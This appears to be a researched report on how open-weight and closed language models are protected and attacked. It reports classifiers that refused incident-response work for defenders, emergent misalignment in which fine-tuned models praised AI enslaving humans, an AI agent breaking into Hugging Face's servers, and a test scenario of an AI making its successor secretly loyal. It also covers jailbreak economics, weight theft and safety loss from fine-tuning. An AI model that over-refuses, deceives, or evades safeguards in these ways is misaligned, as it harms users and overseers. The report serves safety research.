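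Some developers already filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data. OpenAI said it filtered the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big labs are too secretive for outsiders to know how much filtering they do. Biological models are clearer cases. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants), and the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

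The practice is far from universal. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is cheaper because the developer can start with a finished model. A simple version trains the model to minimise

L_retain(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

L_retain is the model's prediction error on text it should still handle well, L_forget is its error on text about the unwanted subject, and λ sets the balance between them. As in RepNoise, the minus sign makes the model worse at the unwanted subject. Other methods train the model on incorrect facts or scramble its activations. A model can score equally well on this objective by losing a fact or by learning not to state it, and learning not to state it usually takes a smaller change to the weights.

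Most of the evidence suggests that unlearning methods leave the knowledge in the weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several common methods on facts that models had learned in pretraining. When a method had preserved the model's other abilities, further training recovered at least 88% of the model's original accuracy.

The same problem appeared by accident in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), which tested another method. The researchers made a model unlearn a set of news articles, then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions to repair its general question answering. Its score on questions about the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1. The instructions were unlikely to contain the news, so the information must have survived in the weights. The model's score for reciting the articles word for word rose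 much less, from 12.3 to 14.3.

Measurements inside models help explain this. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations for the same inputs before and after unlearning. They were nearly identical through the first two-thirds of the model's layers and diverged sharply only near the output. Unlearning had mostly changed how the model turned its knowledge into an answer. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes unlearning's effect to the model paying less attention to certain words in a question. If so, users may be able to recover some "unlearned" knowledge with a prompt, which would also be a problem for closed models.

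In a direct comparison, Rathi and Radford found their token-filtered models ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method. O'Brien and colleagues describe a compromise by Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained a new model to imitate one that had gone through unlearning. The new model learns from the old model's outputs and doesn't inherit the knowledge hidden in the old model's weights. This worked in models of up to 500 million weights and against up to 500 updates of harmful fine-tuning, but it requires training a second model.

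### Teaching conduct during pretraining

Pretraining can also influence how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on web text they had scored for harmfulness. They rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the risks, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They turned those refusals into articles about why the behaviour is wrong. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe text so the model would learn to associate the tag with harmful content.

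All the models then had the same ordinary safety training, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests. The differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
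| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags added | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly less safe, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and propensity differently. Making a pathogen takes precise facts found in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special facts, and a model that has seen few examples of such behaviour may be worse at recognising and refusing it. Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation, since their filtered models lacked medical knowledge but learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones.

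The 8.4% figure may be too optimistic for a downloaded model. It depends on the warning tag and on a text-generation method that avoids continuations likely to produce the tag, and whoever runs the copy can leave that method out. The 20.0% figure doesn't depend on the tag.

There is less evidence about deliberate tampering. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the full recipe with refusals and moral education.

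In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied honesty and control rather than harmful requests. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles in which AI systems misbehave. To test this, they trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different amounts of such text, and then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developer's goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

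| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the training text but had a large effect. However, the researchers generated stories to match the main questions, so some of the improvement on those questions could come from the similarity between training and test. The results on held-out questions, which had no matching stories, make it less likely that this similarity explains the whole effect. Choosing the better of two written options is still much easier than behaving well during a long task.

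The effect also lasted through ordinary post-training on more than two million conversations. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included stories about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average ability fell by at most four percentage points. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer can try this without restarting pretraining.

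These results show that good behaviour learned in pretraining can survive later training that isn't aimed at undoing it, but not that it can survive training by an owner who wants the opposite behaviour. Such an owner doesn't have to find facts the model is missing, so there is less reason to expect the durability seen in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Where filtering works badly

If filtering works best on precise facts from a small share of documents, it should work badly for computer hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as repairing one, and models learn those skills from the huge body of text that teaches programming. A filter broad enough to keep a model from learning them would also make it a poor programmer. None of the filtering experiments described here tried to remove hacking ability, although it is one of the more pressing concerns about open-weight models.

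Even in biology, filters remove useful material. The term list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics". On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but 42% to 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The benchmarks could easily miss this loss. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology knowledge because both overlap with the subjects they wanted to remove. A vaccine researcher might therefore find a filtered model much less useful than its general scores suggest.

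*Position* (2026) argues that developers can also use data filtering for censorship, since a simple keyword filter can remove text about a historical event just as it can remove text about a weapon. Someone who filters a public dataset can affect models whose developers don't know about the change.

A model that knows nothing about pathogens can still flatter its users, invent sources or resist being shut down, so developers who want honest, controllable models need to train for that separately. Filtering did reduce misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' tests, but it removed text about AI rather than dangerous knowledge, and it helped much less than adding good examples.

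### What filtering adds to a closed model

Some jailbreaks get past even a closed model's classifiers, but they yield less if the model never learned the subject. Filtering the training data also helps when customers fine-tune a model through the provider's interface, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals but doesn't teach the missing facts.

A provider that leaves dangerous knowledge out of the weights can't restore it just by changing a setting, even for customers with a good reason to want it, such as vaccine laboratories. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in the weights and training the model to use it only after a special marker. The provider's server adds the marker for approved users, and the model refuses anyone who types the marker into a prompt. This works only while the provider controls the server, because anyone running a downloaded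 or stolen copy can add the marker too.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an arrangement that would hold up better if the model were stolen. The provider filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data and gives trusted customers access to it in a separate database, since filtered models can still use information in a prompt. A thief who took only the weights would escape the provider's classifiers and monitoring but would not have the database. The thief could still retrain the model, and a group able to steal weights from a well-defended company might also be able to collect the material needed. That would take more work than stealing a model trained only to refuse, which would already contain the knowledge.

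## Safeguards that only a hosted model can have

A provider can apply several safeguards in turn to requests for a model, but only while it hosts that model. It may ask customers about their identity and intended use, and give vetted customers a less restricted version. An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. Later, the provider can search stored conversations for people who split a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests, a pattern that a classifier checking one conversation at a time would probably miss.

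If the provider finds an attack, it can throttle or close the attacker's account. It can also retrain a classifier to recognise the attack, which patches the weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

Several imperfect layers can together form a strong defence if they miss different attacks. Suppose three layers each miss one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But one in ten still gets through if all three miss the same attacks because the same disguise works against each layer.

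### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of such a system. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. They used a language model without refusal training to write examples of allowed and forbidden prompts and answers. They then used software to translate, reword and disguise these examples, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results.

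After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. To cover a new danger, the provider can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single approaches that work on nearly every harmful question in a subject. One lucky answer is of little use to a novice, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten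 answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

A software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one attacker appear to have succeeded. The early version also refused far more requests than later ones, so its success at blocking attacks is less impressive.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it with questions about chemical weapons, using jailbreaks that were not in its training data. It refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one participant in a bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding flaws, found a universal jailbreak.

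In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They explain that attackers had learned to disguise harmful material so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. They therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. This more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers.

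To reduce the cost, they put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. The average cost per exchange is then

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of traffic that the first check passes on. In one version, the first check was a small classifier that cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harm in the activations the model has to calculate anyway. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055. That is roughly the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

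The probe also makes the layers of safeguards less alike. The mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by attackers | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
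| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A "serious weakness" here is an attack that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack on the final system got all eight answered. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded what it would have refused.

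The savings in cost are clearer than the gain in strength. Attackers found 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the first system. At that rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none by chance. The systems also protected different models, and some of the tests used different questions and rewards. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

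Getting past a classifier can also make a model's answers worse. Two kinds of disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. By contrast, removing refusals by editing the weights lowered models' scores on general tests by no more than 1.5 points in Arditi and colleagues' study. An attacker who uses a closed model may therefore get a less capable assistant than one who tampers with an equally good open-weight model. But the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

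### How bans change the odds

Classifiers don't have to be perfect if the provider can limit how often someone tries to get past them. Suppose, in an invented example, that one attempt in 1,000 gets past every layer. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the provider closes the account after 20 attempts, the probability falls to 2% per account. No one can impose this limit on a person running a downloaded copy of a model.

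The 2% figure assumes that each person has only one account. Someone who opens 50 accounts has 1,000 attempts again, and a 63% chance of success. An attacker would need about 50 accounts on average, so the cost of an attack depends largely on the price of an account. A success costs about $500 if accounts are $10 each, and about $25,000 if identity checks raise the price of a usable account to $500. This is the main reason for a provider to know who its customers are, even if it never reads their conversations.

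Real attempts aren't independent either, because attackers learn from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 19%.

Differences in skill between attackers also matter. Suppose nine attackers in ten have no chance, while the tenth succeeds on 1% of attempts. The average is still one success in 1,000 attempts, but if each attacker makes 1,000 attempts, only about 10% of them succeed. If the provider bans attackers after 20 attempts, each skilled attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban. A provider that relied on the average would underestimate this risk ninefold.

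An attacker can also practise on an open-weight model or with a less careful provider and arrive with a prompt that works the first time. A ban then comes too late, so the provider has to notice the attack and patch the weakness. A jailbreak shared online stops working for everyone once the provider blocks it, whereas a modified copy of an open-weight model keeps working.

Account bans do little against agent hijacking, because the account belongs to the victim, not the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks still succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries, although developers' reported figures had been improving slightly.

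### How long closed models hold out against experts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly works with developers to attack their safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time the experts needed varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, they got past one leading model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Another, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The time also depended on the subject of the request. With one model, a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request.

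In the same report, an open-weight model withstood attacks for 20 minutes and a well-defended closed model for five hours, but some closed models did no better than the open-weight one. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on difficult science questions explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

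Experts could still bypass OpenAI's safeguards in 2026. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks, and that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports a time of about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more like them.

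*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July 2026 test by FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, which compared four closed models under the same conditions. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each model. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 without finding any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

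The two results for GPT-5.6 can be partly reconciled. FAR.AI combined known techniques, while AISI's experts develop new ones, and OpenAI had patched the attacks that AISI found. A failed search also doesn't prove that no attack would work. Of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 were random combinations. If one random combination in 1,000 worked, 1,000 random attempts would still find nothing 37% of the time.

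FAR.AI's comparison shows how uneven protection is across providers. Someone refused by one provider can try another, so the best safeguards stop only people who need the best model. Everyone else can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards and is still good enough for their purpose.

There is less independent evidence about the newest models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Citing Politico, it adds that the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their 22 September releases with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Results for earlier 2026 models may not apply to the newest ones, because providers can change their classifiers at any time.

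### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 June 2026, which gives an unusually direct view of how much protection can lie outside the weights. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. Anthropic says the two share the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5.

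When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. The user usually gets an answer instead of a refusal, but Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). These switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. In the rest, Anthropic says, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

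Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world for cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers blocked requests outright instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. Safeguards outside the weights were therefore enough to stop this model from succeeding at those tasks. But the tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

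An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak of the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. To help detect them, it keeps all traffic to both models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and searches it for attacks spread over many requests.

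Hosting a model also lets Anthropic match safeguards to customers. It planned to give some biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. A developer can't do this with an open-weight release, because everyone gets the same file.

These safeguards target misuse and don't change the model's own character. In Anthropic's alignment tests, Mythos 5 showed a low level of deception and other misbehaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic expects the same of Fable 5 because it has the same underlying model. Customers of either version therefore depend mainly on training for a model that is honest and accepts correction.

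### Patching and withdrawing Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Amazon researchers had reported a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

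The episode shows that a provider can withdraw a model almost at once, but that weak identity checks make it hard to cut off only certain users. Anthropic could not single out the people covered by the order, so all its other customers lost access too.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The fix made the system flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic also disputed how serious the original problem was, saying that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the government withdrew a capability that other models still offered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

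Disputes of this kind are likely while the industry has no agreed way to rank jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale and asked for comments. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Added ability counts most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating even if it is easy to use. Such a scale would help providers decide which weaknesses to patch first.

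### What the closed advantage depends on

The evidence suggests that closed models' advantage lies in controlled access rather than in more durable training, though no study has tested this directly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but very different safeguards against hacking. Without its classifiers, the model in Sharma and colleagues' automated test refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts. Fine-tuning through a provider's interface can weaken closed models too, as it did GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, Toh and Jain point out that the provider can detect this abuse and revoke access.

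Closed developers may since have found more durable training methods. Outsiders can't check without the weights, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule them out. But a developer whose training could withstand tampering would have less need for classifiers as strict as Fable 5's.

If the inference is right, the advantage lasts only as long as the weights stay secure. Someone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would have the same underlying model as Mythos 5, without any of the classifiers, monitoring or vetting. The thief could also remove the trained refusals. Protecting the weights from theft by outsiders or employees would therefore matter as much for safety as the classifiers do.

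Outsiders know little about how good that protection is. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have themselves reported stronger security and tighter monitoring for new models, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

A rival developer can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model on them. The new model may gain much of the original's skill, and the rival can release it without any safeguards. Anthropic says it has found large-scale distillation attempts. When Fable 5's classifiers detect one, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the rival is at least training on a weaker model's answers.

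### The cost to legitimate users

Most people who ask about hacking or dangerous chemicals have good reasons, but even an accurate classifier will block many of them. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked requests would be harmful.

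Providers can reduce this drawback by covering a narrow subject. The 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. Fable 5's classifiers cover a much wider range of subjects and were triggered in up to 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the difference is still large.

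Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that only slightly fools the classifiers then unlocks the harmless requests inside the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it. The margin also blocks ordinary work. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including those from researchers looking for treatments.

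Safeguards can block cyberdefenders, because their work contains the same material as an attack. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's servers, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they included real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own servers also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving the company.

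Fortune (2026) later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic's safeguards had thus hindered the victim. By the time Fortune reported this, OpenAI had acknowledged that its own models had driven the attack, so its safeguards had failed to stop them.

Hugging Face doesn't see this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further, saying there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refused to work on, but the report includes no independent check of this.

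Sacks has a point when an open-weight model can do the same job, because a refusal then delays the defender but barely slows the attacker, who can download that model too. His argument is weaker for tasks that only the best closed models can do, because a refusal denies the attacker something that isn't available elsewhere. But a classifier judges the text of a request, and in incident response that text looks the same whether an attacker or a defender sends it.

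Vetting customers would help more than interpreting their prompts more accurately. A provider that had already vetted Hugging Face's security team could have switched off the cybersecurity classifiers for that account and kept them on for unvetted users. Anthropic has such a programme for Mythos 5, but it started with a small group of partners, and a company in the middle of an attack can't wait for its application to be approved. Small firms and independent researchers may find it hardest to qualify. Until vetting is quick and widely available, many of them will have good reason to keep an open-weight model ready.

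## Safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Companies that run their own open-weight models often fine-tune them, for instance on customer emails or their own code. They aren't trying to remove the safeguards, so they may not think to check whether they still work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in both open and closed models, and TamperBench found accidental damage in newer models. Research from 2026 offers two detailed explanations, and several teams have found ways to limit the damage.

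### Why harmless updates reach the safeguards

If fine-tuning moved a model's weights in a random direction, it should rarely weaken refusal, because refusal seems to depend on only a small part of the model's billions of weights. On average, only d/n of the squared length of a random change to n weights would fall within any given set of d directions. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 safety-relevant directions (both invented numbers), that is about one part in eight million.

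Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reasoning fails because fine-tuning moves a model's weights along a curved path, not in a random direction. Their account depends on three conditions. Alignment must be very sensitive to changes along a few directions and insensitive to the rest. The first updates must point almost entirely away from the sensitive directions. The curvature of the fine-tuning error must then bend later updates towards them.

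For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of alignment is approximately

½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's answers to safety-related prompts. After training for a time t, the change in the weights is roughly

Δθ ≈ −t · g + ½t² · Hg

Here g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning error, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term is the initial heading, which misses the sensitive directions. The second is the bend. If the part of Hg that lies along the sensitive directions has size γ, the weights drift about ½γt² into them. Putting this drift into the first formula, with λ as the lowest curvature among those directions, gives a loss of at least about

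½ · λ · (½γt²)² = ⅛ · λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss of safety by 16. A model can therefore seem unharmed for a while and then lose its safety quickly. This relationship holds only early in training, while the changes are small.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models on several kinds of data, then had another model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the results when training could change all the weights.

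| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 ordinary instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems seriously damaged one model's safety but did little damage to the other's, so a firm can't judge the risk from its data alone. Springer and colleagues also calculated how far each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but not for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small addition to the weights.

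These experiments support the first condition, because sensitivity lay along a few directions. They didn't test the fourth-power law, and calculating γ takes too much computation for models of this size. The paper calls the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under its three conditions, but nobody has shown how often real fine-tuning meets all three. Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA on conversation summaries and mathematics left its harmfulness at 1.10, almost unchanged.

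### A disturbed route to refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, find that fine-tuning on harmless data does its damage near the model's output. In their account, the model's earlier layers detect a harmful request, and safety training connects that detection to a refusal. The fine-tuning disrupts this connection but leaves the detection intact.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 63.6%, up from 7.3%. Extra safety training beforehand lowered the starting rate to zero in both models, but the same kind of fine-tuning then raised it to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

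Guo and colleagues stress that general ability fell much less than safety. That is clearly true of Qwen, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74% to 70%. Llama's score fell from 69% to 55%. Many companies would notice and reject a loss that large, so the Llama results may overstate how much safety models lose in careful fine-tuning.

To see where refusal failed, the researchers translated the activations at each layer into the words they favoured. In the fine-tuned Llama, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but a large effect is expected there because the first word of an answer comes almost directly from that layer.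 The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative.

Training on 10 safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero in a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough for a model fine-tuned on 5,000. Ten examples could hardly teach a model what counts as harmful across many subjects, so most of that knowledge must have survived the fine-tuning.

The geometric evidence is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues measured sharpness, the curvature in the most sensitive direction. In one part of the last layer, fine-tuning increased sharpness by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions. But they calculated it from the gradient of the refusal's probability. That gradient is tiny when a model is almost certain to refuse and larger when it is less certain, so some of the increase could be a result of lost refusals rather than their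 cause.

Both papers conclude that safety depends on a few directions, and that harmless data doesn't do its damage mainly by pulling directly against safety from the start. Guo and colleagues tested the second point by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. One version of Llama then gave harmful answers 54.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random examples. Choosing low-conflict examples therefore reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

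The two accounts differ on the safe model's curvature before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues' account requires steep curvature along the sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made the curvature about a hundred times flatter, and that during fine-tuning it became steep again only in the last layers. A small λ would also make the loss in the fourth-power formula small, so the papers don't yet form a single theory.

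The amount of training matters to a company whichever account is right. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the released Llama model, 2.4% of harmful requests succeeded after training on 100 examples, and 44.8% did after 5,000. LoRA isn't a dependable safeguard even for small jobs, because in Springer and colleagues' tests it limited the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data in Llama but hardly at all in Qwen3.

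### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model deceptive or hostile while leaving many of its refusals in place. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect the researchers first reported in February 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it.

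The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology when asked ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers chose these questions to reveal misalignment, so the rates don't describe everyday use.

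Three control experiments help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, though they did learn to comply. In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, and this largely prevented the misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply, since a helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher but wouldn't slip it into a customer's program.

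The effect occurs in both open-weight and closed models. Betley and colleagues also found it in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists that model and GPT-4o as the two in which the effect was most pronounced. It also appeared in the version of Qwen without safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the only cause. Weaker models hardly showed it. If that pattern continues, the risk will grow as firms fine-tune more capable models.

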